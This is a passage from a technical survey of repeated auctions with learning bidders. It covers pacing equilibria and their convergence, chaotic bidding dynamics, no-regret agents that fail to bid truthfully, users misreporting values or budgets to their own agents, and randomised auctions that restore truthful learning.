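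An equilibrium need not exist, even with two bidders and two items. Bidder 1 values the items at 0.5 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.3. When bidder 2's multiplier is low, bidder 1 does best by winning both items. Bidder 2 responds by bidding more for item 1, and the two drive up each other's multipliers. Once bidder 2's multiplier passes 5/12, bidder 1 does better to give up item 1 and win only item 2, for which it needs a multiplier just 0.3 times bidder 2's. After at most a short contest over item 2, bidder 2 also cuts its multiplier, since it can now win item 1 for much less, and bidder 1 then wants both items again.

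No pair of multipliers is stable here, even if each bidder ignores gains of up to 0.08. Deciding whether a market has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

This result doesn't carry over to second-price auctions. Without budgets, a multiplier of 1 is a dominant strategy, so everyone bidding truthfully is always an equilibrium. With budgets, pacing equilibria always exist, although they may be hard to find. The instability in first-price auctions comes from bidders trying to pay less for items they are already winning, which a second-price winner can't do by lowering its own bid.

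### When the bidders do settle

The hardness proofs depend on bidders like V, which always win an item and pay a price set by someone who has no chance of winning it. In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (November 2026), Afiouni and Kroer study markets where bidders compete more closely. They model a market with so many different items that each bidder's spending changes smoothly with everyone's multipliers.

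When a rival raises its multiplier, a bidder's spending changes in two ways. The bidder pays more for the items it still wins with that rival as the runner-up (the *price effect*). It also loses items it had only narrowly won from the rival, and stops paying for them (the *displacement effect*). The bidder's own multiplier affects its spending only by changing which close contests it wins, so displacement measures how much control the bidder has over its spending.

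Suppose a bidder spends 100 and has one rival, which sets the price of everything the bidder wins. If the rival bids 1% more, the price effect adds 1 to the bidder's spending. If displacement takes away 0.8, spending rises by 0.2. A 1% cut in the bidder's own multiplier saves 0.8, so a 0.25% cut brings spending back to the budget. If displacement takes away only 0.3, spending rises by 0.7 and a 1% cut saves only 0.3, so the bidder has to cut its multiplier by about 2.3%. Adjustments die out in the first market because each reaction is a quarter the size of the change that caused it, whereas in the second each reaction is more than twice as large as its cause.

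Afiouni and Kroer call the condition behind this *own-spend dominance*, which means that a bidder's spending responds more to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers combined. They show that this holds exactly when displacement offsets more than half of the price effect, counting each rival's displacement only up to that rival's own price effect.

If the condition holds for every bidder whenever that bidder spends exactly its budget, the market has only one pacing equilibrium, and best responses converge to it from any starting point. If the condition holds at every multiplier the bidders might use, gradual methods also converge. These include a version of the auction-by-auction update that bidders run on their own payments, which converges if the items are drawn independently from one distribution and the steps shrink over time.

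The condition fails when one bidder wins every item by a wide margin. A small change in that bidder's own multiplier doesn't affect its spending, but a 1% rise in the runner-up's bids raises the winner's spending by 1%. To get back within its budget, the winner has to lower its multiplier until it starts losing items, which may take a large cut.

Afiouni and Kroer quantify "dominant" by assuming that each bidder's value varies randomly from one impression to the next around a typical level for that kind of item. With moderate variation, displacement offsets the whole price effect for a bidder that wins up to 61.8% of the items of a given kind, and more than half of it for one that wins less than 86.6%. The condition therefore holds for a bidder that wins less than 86.6% of every kind of item it buys. It also holds if more than half of the bidder's spending goes to kinds of which it wins at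 most 61.8%, whatever its share of the other kinds.

These shares stay low when each kind of item has enough comparable rivals. The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the bidder bids its full value and every rival uses its lowest possible equilibrium multiplier, which is its budget divided by its total value for all the items. With the same amount of variation, one rival for each kind of item is enough if it bids half as much as the bidder in this case. If each rival bids only a tenth as much, the formula requires sixteen for each kind. This is demanding where budgets are small, since a rival whose budget is a tenth of its total value is assumed to bid only a tenth of its value for each item. A market with hundreds of advertisers may not meet the requirement if few of them want the same impressions.

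A market that fails the test may still be stable, because own-spend dominance is only a sufficient condition. Afiouni and Kroer leave open how often markets settle without it. They also extend the result to finite markets. If the items are a large enough random sample from a market that meets slightly stronger conditions, best responses quickly reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability.

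First-price markets always meet the condition when bidders are spending money. A rival's higher bid can take items away from a bidder but can't make it pay more for the ones it keeps. Pacing equilibria in first-price auctions are therefore unique and easy to compute, although the multipliers are not best responses. With second-price payments, a single bidder has a simple problem because it only has to find one number, but rivals can change its spending without taking any items from it.

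### Chaos under return-on-spend limits

Some learning bidders may never settle, and their bids may be unpredictable. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (February 2026) prove this in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* for second-price auctions where bidders have a return-on-spend limit instead of a budget. Each bidder maximises the value it receives, which must be at least as much as it pays, and usually bids above its value. It raises its multiplier when its value exceeds its payments and lowers it when its payments exceed its value.

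In one example, two bidders compete for two items, and each values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1. If both use the same multiplier m, each wins its favourite and pays m, the rival's bid for that item. Each bidder then replaces m with m·exp(η(2 − m)), where η is the step size. The multiplier stops changing at m = 2, where each bidder pays its full value.

| Step size η | What happens to m |
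|---|---|
| below 1 | settles at 2 if it starts nearby |
| ln 3, about 1.10 | can alternate between 1 and 3 |
| ln 5, about 1.61, or more | chaotic |

Chaos here means that, for some starting points, m follows paths that neither settle nor repeat. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a stronger form of chaos for some of these markets, in which a tiny difference in the starting point grows until the two paths no longer resemble each other.

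Chaos of this kind depends on large steps, and the guarantees for adaptive pacing assume small ones. In this example, the chaos also disappears if bidders never let their multipliers fall below 1. But Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on step size, because their bidders adjust continuously. They show that a market can imitate, to any accuracy, a large class of physical systems, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. In their simulation of the resulting market, small differences doubled about every five units of time. Earlier work on such markets had found only quasiperiodic behaviour, which never repeats exactly but is regular enough to predict.

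Chaos doesn't always change average revenue or average total value. In the two-item example, both stay at 4, the same as when the bidders settle. In another market, with a single bidder and reserve prices, both fall well below their equilibrium level of 2.

This doesn't prove that budget pacing can be chaotic, because a budgeted bidder reacts only to its spending, while these bidders react to value minus payments and can have multipliers above 1. But the proofs use a similar component. To make one multiplier move in the opposite direction to another, Anagnostides and colleagues use a bidder that always wins an item at a price set by a rival's multiplier, much like V in the NOT gate. This similarity makes chaos under budgets plausible in markets where bidders set one another's prices without competing closely.

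### What the learned strategy is

A single bidder in a stable market learns one number, the multiplier that uses up its budget. In a market of learners that meets Afiouni and Kroer's condition, each bidder still learns one number, but that number depends on every bidder's values and budget. A new rival or a change in one competitor's budget can shift it even if the bidder's own values and budget stay the same.

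If there are several equilibria, values and budgets alone don't determine the multiplier. Bidder 1 in the four-item market could end up bidding its true values or a hundredth of them. Which one it learns may depend on where the bidders' multipliers started and how quickly each adjusted. Its budget alone therefore can't explain why it bids a hundredth of its values, since the same budget is compatible with no shading.

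When bidders cycle, no final multiplier exists. Bidder 1 in the six-item example is truthful at some points in the cycle and bids about half its value at others, and neither is what it has learned. We can describe only the rule it uses to adjust its bids and the averages that rule produces over time. Regret measures one such average, and some guarantees about total value also hold without convergence. A single snapshot of the bids, or a simulation that stops after a few dozen rounds, may reflect only part of the cycle.

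## Learning agents that leave truthful bidding without any budget

In a truthful auction, a utility maximiser with no budget limit should bid its value, but a software agent that has to learn this from auction results may never do so. All the bidders in this section are utility maximisers with no budget limit, and their agents bid below the values they work with only because of how they learn.

### No-regret learners

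*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two users who each tell a software agent what an item is worth to them. The agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. The users' values never change, bids come in fixed steps such as whole cents, and no agent bids above the value its user reported.

An agent's regret here is how much worse it does than the best fixed bid in hindsight. A no-regret agent's regret per auction shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows. Kolumbus and Nisan cite analyses of large advertising data sets in which real bids were largely consistent with this property.

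Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret method. The agent starts with a weight of 1 on every possible bid and chooses its bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each auction it calculates the gain u that each bid would have earned and multiplies that bid's weight by exp(ηu), where η is a small learning rate. This requires knowing the rival's bid, whereas a pacing agent needs to see only its own payment.

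Suppose an agent with a value of 0.5 can bid any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the rival bids 0.2, bids of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would each have gained 0.3, so their weights rise by 3%. A bid of 0.2 would have tied, so its weight rises by 1.5%, and the weights on 0 and 0.1 stay the same. If the rival bids 0.7, all the agent's possible bids lose, and no weight changes.

Multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate is a mean-based method, a class that Braverman and colleagues defined in 2018. A mean-based agent almost never places a bid whose total gain so far is well below that of some other bid. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, point out that the class is fragile. Multiplicative weights no longer belongs to it if the learning rate falls over time, as it does in most versions that run indefinitely.

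### A losing agent that stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that two multiplicative-weights agents with the same learning rate don't reach the truthful outcome in a second-price auction. The agent with the higher value ends up always winning, with its bids spread evenly between the two agents' values. The other agent keeps bidding every amount from 0 to its value with positive probability, and higher bids are at least as likely as lower ones. The winner therefore pays less on average than the loser's value.

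In their simulation, the two agents have values of 1 and 0.5. After a short initial phase, the agent with a value of 1 always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would pay under truthful bidding. If the losing agent had learned nothing and bid uniformly at random between 0 and 0.5, the average price would have been 0.25, so learning barely changed its bids.

The proof follows the feedback that each agent receives:

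1. For the agent with a value of 0.5, a bid of 0.5 never does worse than a lower one, so its weight never falls relative to the others. If there are 51 possible bids, the agent bids 0.5 at least once in every 51 auctions on average.
2. Whenever it does, the other agent would have gained 0.5 from any bid above 0.5 and nothing from any bid below. The weights on its low bids shrink by the same factor each time, so it soon stops placing them.
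3. The losing agent's weights change only when the winner bids 0.5 or less. The number of such auctions is roughly proportional to 1/η, and each one shifts the weights by an amount proportional to η. The total shift is therefore limited, however long the run and however small η is.
4. All bids above 0.5 earn the winner the same amount, so their weights stay equal.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that truthful bidding is dominant, which means that a bid of 0.5 is never worse than any other. Once the rival always bids above 0.5, the losing agent earns 0 whether it bids 0.5, 0.1 or any other amount available to it, so its regret is nearly zero. The winner has no regret either, because its own bid doesn't set the price.

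The same problem can arise in any VCG auction with fixed values, since all bids that lead to the same allocation produce identical feedback. Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of learners, including all mean-based ones, almost never plays an action that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other action always earns more. Their guarantee doesn't rule out underbidding in a second-price auction, which is only weakly dominated because it often earns the same as truthful bidding.

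The average price also depends on the initial weights, although the result holds for any initial weights that give every bid some probability. An agent that started with nearly all its weight on its user's value would keep bidding that value, because the weight on it never falls relative to the weights on other bids. A platform that supplies the bidding agents could set them up this way.

Kolumbus and Nisan found the same pattern in simulations of another common learning method, "follow the perturbed leader", and in generalised second-price auctions with two ad slots. They expect the revenue loss to be smaller in real markets, where many advertisers compete and the participants vary from auction to auction, but they think it is far from clear that the loss is small.

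A low bid from a learning agent is therefore weak evidence that its user is short of money. In a single auction, the agent that bids 0.25 for an item worth 0.5 looks the same as a paced bidder with a multiplier of 0.5. Over many auctions the two would differ, because the paced bidder adjusts its multiplier according to its spending, while this agent spends nothing and keeps varying its bids at random.

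### Exaggerating to one's own agent

Since the winner pays less than the loser's value, a user can gain by lying to its own agent. Suppose one user values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. If both tell their agents the truth, the user with 0.4 loses nearly every auction and gains almost nothing. If that user instead tells its agent that the item is worth 1, the agents behave as in the simulation. Its agent always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, so the user gains about 0.13 per auction on average, even though it sometimes pays more than 0.4.

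In a single second-price auction, overbidding could not help this user, because it would pay 0.5 against a truthful rival. Here the exaggerated report helps by changing what the rival learns. The exaggerating agent soon stops placing bids that the rival could beat, so the rival wins too rarely to learn that higher bids are worthwhile. The proof that truth-telling is dominant takes the rivals' bids as given, but here those bids depend on the exaggerating agent's earlier bids.

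A larger exaggeration works better. As the reported value rises, the agent bids below its rival less often and the rival's bids stay closer to an even spread, so the average price approaches half of the rival's reported value. A user whose true value is 0.4 can therefore profit from exaggerating against any rival that reports somewhat less than 0.8.

The users are therefore playing a game in which each chooses what value to report to their agent. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in which one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports a value low enough to lose. In the earlier example with values of 0.4 and 0.5, if the user with value 0.4 reports 2, the other can win only by reporting more than 2. That user would then pay about 1 on average for an item worth 0.5 to them, so they do better to lose. The roles can also be reversed, so the item may go to either user.

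The loser is indifferent among all losing reports, including its true value. But its report determines what the winner pays, which is about half the loser's report if the winner's report is very high. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that they can't reasonably predict the seller's revenue. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) extends the analysis to other kinds of games and shows that users generally have an incentive to misreport to their own agents. A user can also misstate a budget to an agent, which is a separate form of manipulation.

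### Why first-price auctions behave differently

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an agent that always wins still gains by bidding less. It keeps lowering its bid until the other agent starts to win and learns from those wins to raise its own bids. This feedback keeps the price from settling far below the lower of the two agents' values.

Low regret alone doesn't guarantee this. In one example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two agents each have a value of 1 and always place the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often. A coin toss decides each tie, so each agent gains about 0.271 per auction on average. A fixed bid just above 0.73 would win every time but gain slightly less than 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better. The agents therefore have no regret, although the average price is only about 0.46.

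Mean-based agents can't settle on such a pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents' bids settle into a stable long-run distribution in a first-price auction, the agent with the higher value wins almost always and pays roughly the lower value. Each user then faces the same prices as in a second-price auction with truthful rivals, and so has no lasting reason to lie to their agent. Users do have a reason to misreport to their agents in a second-price auction, even though that auction is truthful for people who bid directly and the first-price auction is not.

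The theorem assumes that the bids settle. In *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) prove a similar result without that assumption for online gradient ascent, in which an agent shifts its bid probabilities in whichever direction raises its expected gain. With whole-number values and bids, average revenue is at most 2 below the second-highest value, and the average total value is at most 2 below the highest. Only the two bidders with the highest values need to use the method, as long as the others don't bid above their values.

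The advantage of first-price payments doesn't extend to auctions for several slots. In Kolumbus and Nisan's two-slot example, the lower slot gets half as many clicks, and two users both value a click at 1. In the equilibrium between the users, one reports an extremely high value and the other reports about 0.54. The seller gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users report truthfully, and the users keep the rest.

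### Exploration and changing values

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, prove that mean-based learners do become truthful in second-price auctions and in VCG auctions for several ad slots. Unlike Kolumbus and Nisan, they assume that every bidder draws a new value in each round and begins with a long exploration phase in which it bids at random, ignoring its value.

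The agents keep a separate record for each possible value. For any value v and any other bid b, the highest rival bid has some chance of being exactly b, in which case bidding v can earn more than bidding b, either by winning an item worth buying or by avoiding one that costs too much. This chance exists during exploration because the rivals bid at random, and afterwards because their values keep changing, even if every rival has become truthful. The truthful bid's lead therefore keeps growing throughout the run.

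The theorem requires the highest rival value to have at least a probability τ of taking each possible level. The chance that a bidder fails to bid its value is then at most

Hγₜ + 4·exp(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)),

where H is the number of possible values, n is the number of bidders, T₀ is the length of the exploration phase, and γₜ is a mean-based learner's probability of placing a clearly inferior bid, which shrinks over time. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the second term falls to 1% only after about 7.7 million exploratory bids. In the VCG version, T₀ is also multiplied by the square of the smallest difference in click rates between neighbouring slots, so a difference of 0.1 makes the required phase 100 times as long.

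These requirements are probably much stricter than necessary. In experiments with two agents and ten values, bids converged much faster than the theory requires. These agents usually chose the bid that had done best so far and occasionally a random one. Agents that used a neural network to choose among 100 bids also became truthful.

Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference between the two results to the exploration phase. A long enough phase would help even if values were fixed, because the agent with the lower value would see many rival bids below its own value. But the last step up to the true value adds little profit. With ten possible bids and a rival that bids at random, an agent with a value of 0.5 earns only 0.005 more per auction by bidding 0.5 than by bidding 0.4.

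A typical learning rate for multiplicative weights over a million auctions would be about 0.0015. At that rate, a bid of 0.4 becomes a hundred times less likely than a bid of 0.5 after about 600,000 exploratory auctions, while a bid of 0.1 does so after about 38,000. Exploration would therefore soon bring the price closer to 0.5, but reaching fully truthful bidding would take more than half the run. With fixed values, learning would also stop once exploration ended and the other agent always won.

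Changing values don't have this drawback, so they matter more in a long run. Advertising falls between the two cases. An advertiser's value for a click may stay the same for weeks, while the chance of a click varies with the viewer. If this often changes which advertiser has the highest value, the losing agents keep receiving feedback. If one advertiser outbids the others for nearly every viewer, the fixed-value result is the better guide.

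### Unequal learning rates

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) returns to fixed values and shows that the problem affects every deterministic truthful auction for a single item, not just the second-price auction, provided the winner gains when both bidders are truthful. In such an auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, and the loser pays nothing. Once the winner's bids are safely above that level, the loser gets the same feedback whatever it bids.

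The proof allows the agents to have different learning rates. The losing agent gets useful feedback in about 1/η_W auctions, where η_W is the winner's learning rate, and each of these auctions shifts the loser's weights in proportion to the loser's own learning rate, η_R. The total shift therefore depends on η_R/η_W. If this ratio stays bounded as the run gets longer, the loser keeps underbidding. If the ratio grows without limit, the loser learns to bid its value in many truthful auctions, including the second-price auction.

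If the winner uses a learning rate of 1/√T and the loser uses 1/T^(1/4), then over a million auctions the rates are 0.001 and about 0.032. The loser learns about 32 times as fast, and the ratio grows with T. But the faster rate gives a worse regret bound. The usual bound for multiplicative weights with learning rate η grows with 1/η + ηT, which is of order √T at the slower rate and T^(3/4) at the faster one.

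Users also can't tell in advance which of them should learn faster, because that depends on whose value turns out to be lower. Aggarwal and colleagues note that if the learning rates are set before two values are drawn from the same distribution, the loser fails to become truthful at least half the time.

Aggarwal and colleagues cite experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz and by Rawat on agents that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-term payoff of each action. The agents became truthful in second-price auctions but colluded in first-price ones, the reverse of the pattern for mean-based agents. A seller therefore can't choose the better payment rule without knowing how the bidders learn.

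### Randomising the auction

The losing agent stops learning because truthful bidding is no better for it than bidding low. Aggarwal and colleagues correct this with strictly incentive-compatible auctions, in which a truthful bid is strictly better than any other, whatever the rivals bid. If every untruthful bid earns at least some fixed amount less than a truthful one, an agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of its untruthful bids. Any no-regret agent must therefore be truthful in nearly all auctions. Mean-based agents also become truthful in the final rounds, not just on average.

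Their example is the "staircase" auction, for two bidders whose values and bids lie between 0 and 1. The auctioneer picks one of them with equal probability and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid. The payment rule makes the auction truthful. If bids can take any value between 0 and 1, the auctioneer can get the same result by offering the chosen bidder the item at a random price in that range and selling if its bid is at least that price. A bidder with value v that bids b then loses (v − b)²/4 on average compared with bidding v, so even a bidder with a low value gets useful feedback.

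With truthful bids of 1 and 0.5, this auction on its own raises about 0.31 on average, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction, and the item often goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. But the seller can limit it to a small share of sales. If 3% of auctions are staircase auctions and the rest are second-price auctions, revenue is about 0.494 per auction once the agents are truthful. With second-price auctions alone, the agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation paid about 0.27.

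As runs get longer, the share of staircase auctions can shrink towards zero and the agents will still learn to bid the values their users report. Each agent learns this whatever the other agents do, so an exaggerated report no longer lowers the price, and users have almost nothing to gain by lying to their agents.

When two fully rational bidders draw their values independently from the same well-behaved distribution, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item, earns the seller as much as any auction can. Aggarwal and colleagues show that when the bidders are mean-based learners, a randomised auction can earn more in the long run.

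The randomisation still loses the seller some revenue in a run of limited length. Aggarwal and colleagues measure this loss as "auctioneer regret", the seller's total revenue shortfall compared with a second-price auction with truthful bids. If the seller uses the same mixture throughout, with a share q of staircase auctions, the agents learn faster when q is larger, but the seller loses more revenue afterwards. At the usual learning rate of about 1/√T, the loss during learning grows roughly as √T/q and the loss afterwards as qT. Their sum is smallest when q is about 1/T^(1/4), which gives a total of order T^(3/4). No single truthful auction can do better for every pair of values.

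The seller does better by using only the staircase auction at first and then switching once to an ordinary second-price auction, which lowers the regret to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The agents remain truthful after the switch because no other bid can earn more than the truthful one in a second-price auction. The seller has to fix the time of the switch in advance, since a time that depended on the bids would give bidders a reason to distort them. Some loss is unavoidable even if the seller can change the auction every round, because agents with a learning rate of 1/√T need about √T auctions to move away from their starting bids.

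These bounds also grow with the number of possible bids. With ten steps between 0 and 1 and T = 1 million auctions, the bound for the switching method is about 100√T, or 100,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulated market, the shortfall without randomisation would be about 230,000 over as many auctions. The seller's advantage is therefore clear over very long runs, but the theory guarantees little for short ones.

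### Payments between agents

A bidder can also pay a rival's agent to bid low. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user set a policy for how much its agent pays the other agents, based on the bids in each auction. They prove that in a second-price auction where the top two values differ, making no payments is never an equilibrium between the users, whichever no-regret method the agents use.

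Suppose the values are again 1 and 0.5. The first user instructs its agent to pay the second agent 0.01 whenever the first agent bids 1 and the second bids 0, and to pay the second agent 5 whenever the first bids anything but 1. The larger payment is a penalty that makes 1 strictly the best bid for the first agent. The second agent can't win at a profit against a bid of 1, and it earns the 0.01 only by bidding 0, so it learns to bid 0.

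The first user then wins every auction at a price of zero and gains 0.99, compared with about 0.73 without payments and 0.5 with truthful bidding. The second user gains 0.01. The seller earns some revenue only while the agents are learning. The penalty of 5 costs the first user almost nothing in the long run, because its agent soon learns to avoid it. The second user can't profitably pay the first agent to bid lower, because the payment would have to outweigh the penalty.

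Payments also help bidders in first-price auctions, though the seller keeps some revenue. With the same two values, Kolumbus and colleagues find that if the first user can only pay the other agent for bidding 0, the best payment for the first user is 0.25 each time. This raises the first user's gain from 0.5 to about 0.56 per auction and the second's from 0 to 0.25. By their formulas, the seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.10.

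## Exploiting a budgeted learner and misstating one's own limits

A bidder that follows a fixed learning rule is predictable, so a strategic rival can bid untruthfully to change what the learner does next. Users can try something similar by giving their own autobidders a false value or budget. Either tactic can be profitable even for a bidder with no budget limit, as long as another bidder has one.

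### The Stackelberg value

Economists measure this kind of advantage against the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player choose its best response. A patient rival can usually earn about this much against a learner by repeating the same strategy until the learner finds its best response. The learner is manipulable if the rival can earn more than this by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

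A budget changes this measure, because a budgeted player may do better by changing its strategy partway through. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, by Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, defines a Budgeted Stackelberg Equilibrium to allow for this. The strategic player divides the run into phases and uses one fixed, possibly randomised, strategy in each. The learner plays a best response within each phase, and the strategic player's total spending must stay within its budget. Two phases are always enough for a player with one budget.

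The opening example is a simple game rather than an auction. Each round, both players pick X or Y. If both pick X, each earns 3 and the strategic player pays 3 from its budget. If both pick Y, each earns 1 and nobody pays. If their choices differ, both earn nothing. The strategic player can spend at most 1/2 per round on average.

Suppose the strategic player picks X with the same probability in every round. The learner prefers X only if that probability is above a quarter, which would cost the strategic player more than 0.75 per round. The best strategy the strategic player can afford is to pick Y every time and earn 1.

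The strategic player does better by picking X for the first sixth of the rounds and Y for the rest. The learner soon matches its choice in each phase, so the strategic player earns 3 per round in the first phase and 1 per round in the second. It earns 4/3 and spends exactly 1/2 per round on average. Picking X at random in one round out of six would earn only 5/6 per round, because the learner would stay on Y throughout.

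A player without a budget would gain nothing from a second phase against a learner that responds instantly, because the player could use the better of the two strategies throughout.

### The same advantage in an auction

The main results concern second-price auctions with two budgeted value maximisers, a learner and a strategic rival.

Fikioris and colleagues give an example in which the rival values every item at 1. The learner values an item at 1/2 in a third of the auctions and at 1 in the rest, and has a target spend of 1 per auction. Suppose the rival's target spend is 1/8 per auction and the learner wins ties.

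In the first half of the run, the rival always bids what the learner would bid for an item worth 1. The learner wins the two thirds of auctions in which its value is 1, and pays its own multiplier each time. The learner's multiplier settles at 1.5, where it pays an average of 1 per auction. The rival wins the remaining third at 0.75 each. In the second half, the rival bids only what the learner would bid for an item worth 1/2, so the rival wins nothing. Over the whole run, the rival wins a sixth of the auctions and spends 1/8 per auction.

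The rival's best fixed strategy switches at random between the same two bids. The learner's multiplier then settles at 1.75, so each of the rival's wins costs 0.875 and the rival can afford only a seventh of the auctions. If the rival instead splits the run into phases, it can make all its purchases while the learner's multiplier is low.

In another example, the rival needs only one phase, but its bids aren't proportional to its values. Both bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target spend of 1 per auction. If both pace, their multipliers settle at 6 and each wins items worth 1/3 per auction on average. A strategic rival's best bids rise in a straight line from about 1.6 for an item worth 0 to about 4.4 for an item worth 1. It then wins items worth about 0.36 per auction, while the learner's average falls to about 0.29.

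The high bids on worthless items make the learner pay more for what it wins, which keeps its multiplier at about 4.8 instead of 6. If the learner's multiplier stayed at 4.8, the rival could earn about 0.37 with proportional bids. But the learner would then spend only about 0.71 per auction, so it would raise its multiplier.

### A limit on what the rival can gain

A rival might hope to earn even more by changing its bids too fast for the learner to keep up. Fikioris and colleagues prove that this fails against a simple form of pacing. After each auction, the learner replaces its multiplier α with

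α + η(γ − p),

where η is the step size, γ the target spend and p the payment. The earlier pacing rule adjusted the shadow price μ instead, which kept bids at or below values. Here α can rise above 1, as a value maximiser requires. Engineers call this a proportional controller, because each correction is proportional to the overspending or underspending.

If values are at most 1 and the learner starts with α no higher than γ, it never runs out of money. Once α is at or below γ, the learner can't pay more than γ in one auction, so its multiplier stops falling.

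The theorem assumes that each auction's pair of values is drawn independently from one fixed joint distribution. With a step size of order T^(−2/3), the rival's expected total value over T auctions exceeds its Budgeted Stackelberg value by at most order T^(2/3), no matter how the rival adapts its bids. For a million auctions, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per auction, which is then multiplied by a constant that depends on the budgets and the distribution of values. The result also covers first-price auctions if the learner has to use a single multiplier.

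Under the theorem, the rival can still earn the Budgeted Stackelberg value. The learner in the evenly spread example loses about an eighth of what it would win if both bidders paced. The theorem also covers only one learner and one rival.

### Why the learner is hard to exploit

The proof treats the rival's problem as one of planning over the whole run:

1. Instead of enforcing the rival's budget directly, charge it a fixed shadow price for each unit it spends. Its best average reward against a learner that always responds best, after this charge, is a number R.
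2. The learner's rule has no randomness, and everything it remembers is in α. The rival's future prospects therefore depend only on α and the number of auctions left.
3. Assign every α a number that bounds how much extra the rival could still extract from a learner at that multiplier. This number is largest when α is low, because the rival then wins items cheaply.
4. Show that the rival can earn more than R in an auction only if the learner underspends on average. Underspending raises α, which uses up at least as much of the future advantage as the rival has just gained, apart from a small error.

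The rival can restore its advantage only by making the learner overspend, which requires the rival to earn less than R for a time. Its total extra gain is therefore at most its initial advantage, of order 1/η, plus accumulated errors of order T√η. A step size η of order T^(−2/3) makes both terms of order T^(2/3).

The argument depends on the learner's state being a single number. Fikioris and colleagues show what can go wrong when it is not, using a game with three actions and no budgets. The actions form a cycle, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The rival earns 1 when both players choose the same action. The learner earns 1 by choosing the action right after the rival's, 1/2 by choosing the one after that, and nothing by matching the rival.

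The rival's Stackelberg value is 1/3, because the learner's best response is never an action that the rival plays more than a third of the time. The rival can earn more if the learner uses online gradient descent, which shifts the learner's probabilities a little towards better actions after every round. When the learner is playing action 1, the rival also plays action 1 and keeps earning while the learner gradually moves to action 2. The rival switches to action 2 as soon as the learner has fully moved there. The rival's average reward is 1/2, and it was 0.498 in a simulation of 100,000 rounds.

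This learner adapts quickly and has low regret over every stretch of the run, but those properties alone don't prevent manipulation. The rival succeeds because the learner's three probabilities can move in a loop back to their starting values without the rival losing what it gained, whereas a single multiplier can return to an earlier level only by reversing its path.

### When the learner's values can be almost zero

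The theorem also requires that whenever the learner's value is above zero, it is at least a fixed fraction ε > 0 of the rival's. This holds if values are in whole cents and have an upper limit.

Without this assumption, a rival can nearly double its Budgeted Stackelberg value in one example. The rival always has a value of 1 and a very small budget. The learner's value is 1 half the time and otherwise between 0 and 1/2, usually extremely close to 0. The Budgeted Stackelberg strategy wins every auction in the first half of the run where the learner's value is low, then stops, which gives the rival an average value of 1/4 per auction over the whole run.

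The rival can do better by switching to a tiny fixed bid slightly before the halfway point. The learner then pays very little, so its multiplier climbs. In a run of a million auctions with the most extreme values tested, the multiplier rises from 1 to about 26, but the learner's low values are so close to 0 that its bids on them stay very close to 0 too. At the end of the run, the rival's bid of about 0.005 still beats the learner in roughly 92% of the auctions in which the learner's value is low, so the rival keeps winning for almost nothing while the learner is still adjusting.

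In simulations of 100,000 to 10 million auctions, the rival earned close to 0.49 per auction instead of 0.25. The advantage disappears as runs get longer, but too slowly to make much practical difference. A platform could reduce the risk by treating values below some minimum as zero, although the learner would then give up those items.

### Misreporting to a pacing system

Most advertisers leave the choice of multiplier to an autobidder. The previous section showed that misreporting a value to a no-regret agent can be profitable even without budgets. Budgets add another reason to misreport, because a false report can change rivals' multipliers.

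Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which two bidders compete for two items in second-price auctions. Bidder 1 values each item at 100 but has a budget of 0.99. Bidder 2 has no budget limit and values the items at 0.98 and 101. With truthful reports, neither bidder needs to scale its bids. Bidder 1 wins item 1 for 0.98, and bidder 2 wins item 2 for 100 and gains 1.

If bidder 2 reports a value of 1 for item 1 instead of 0.98, bidder 1 can no longer afford the whole item. Bidder 1's multiplier has to fall to 0.01, which also cuts its bid on item 2 from 100 to 1. Bidder 2 then wins item 2 for 1 and gains about 100. The 2% exaggeration multiplies bidder 2's gain by about a hundred, even though each auction is truthful on its own and bidder 2 has no budget limit.

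To find out how often this matters, Conitzer and colleagues generated 40 random markets with four items and 2 to 20 bidders. In each market, one bidder could multiply its reported budget by 0.6 to 1.4 and its reported value by 0.5 to 1.4, while the others reported truthfully. The researchers computed the pacing equilibrium for each combination and checked whether any false report earned the bidder more than a truthful one.

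As the number of bidders grew, both the share of markets where misreporting helped and the gain from it fell sharply. In a finer search over 50 markets with 6 to 14 bidders, a false report helped in only one. With many bidders, one bidder's report is less likely to set the prices that a particular rival pays.

This is encouraging, but four items is very few, and the number of bidders is only a rough measure of competition. The tests also let a bidder change its values only by scaling them all by the same factor. This suits advertisers that report one value per click, but not bidders that can bid separately on each item.

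### Choosing which budget to declare

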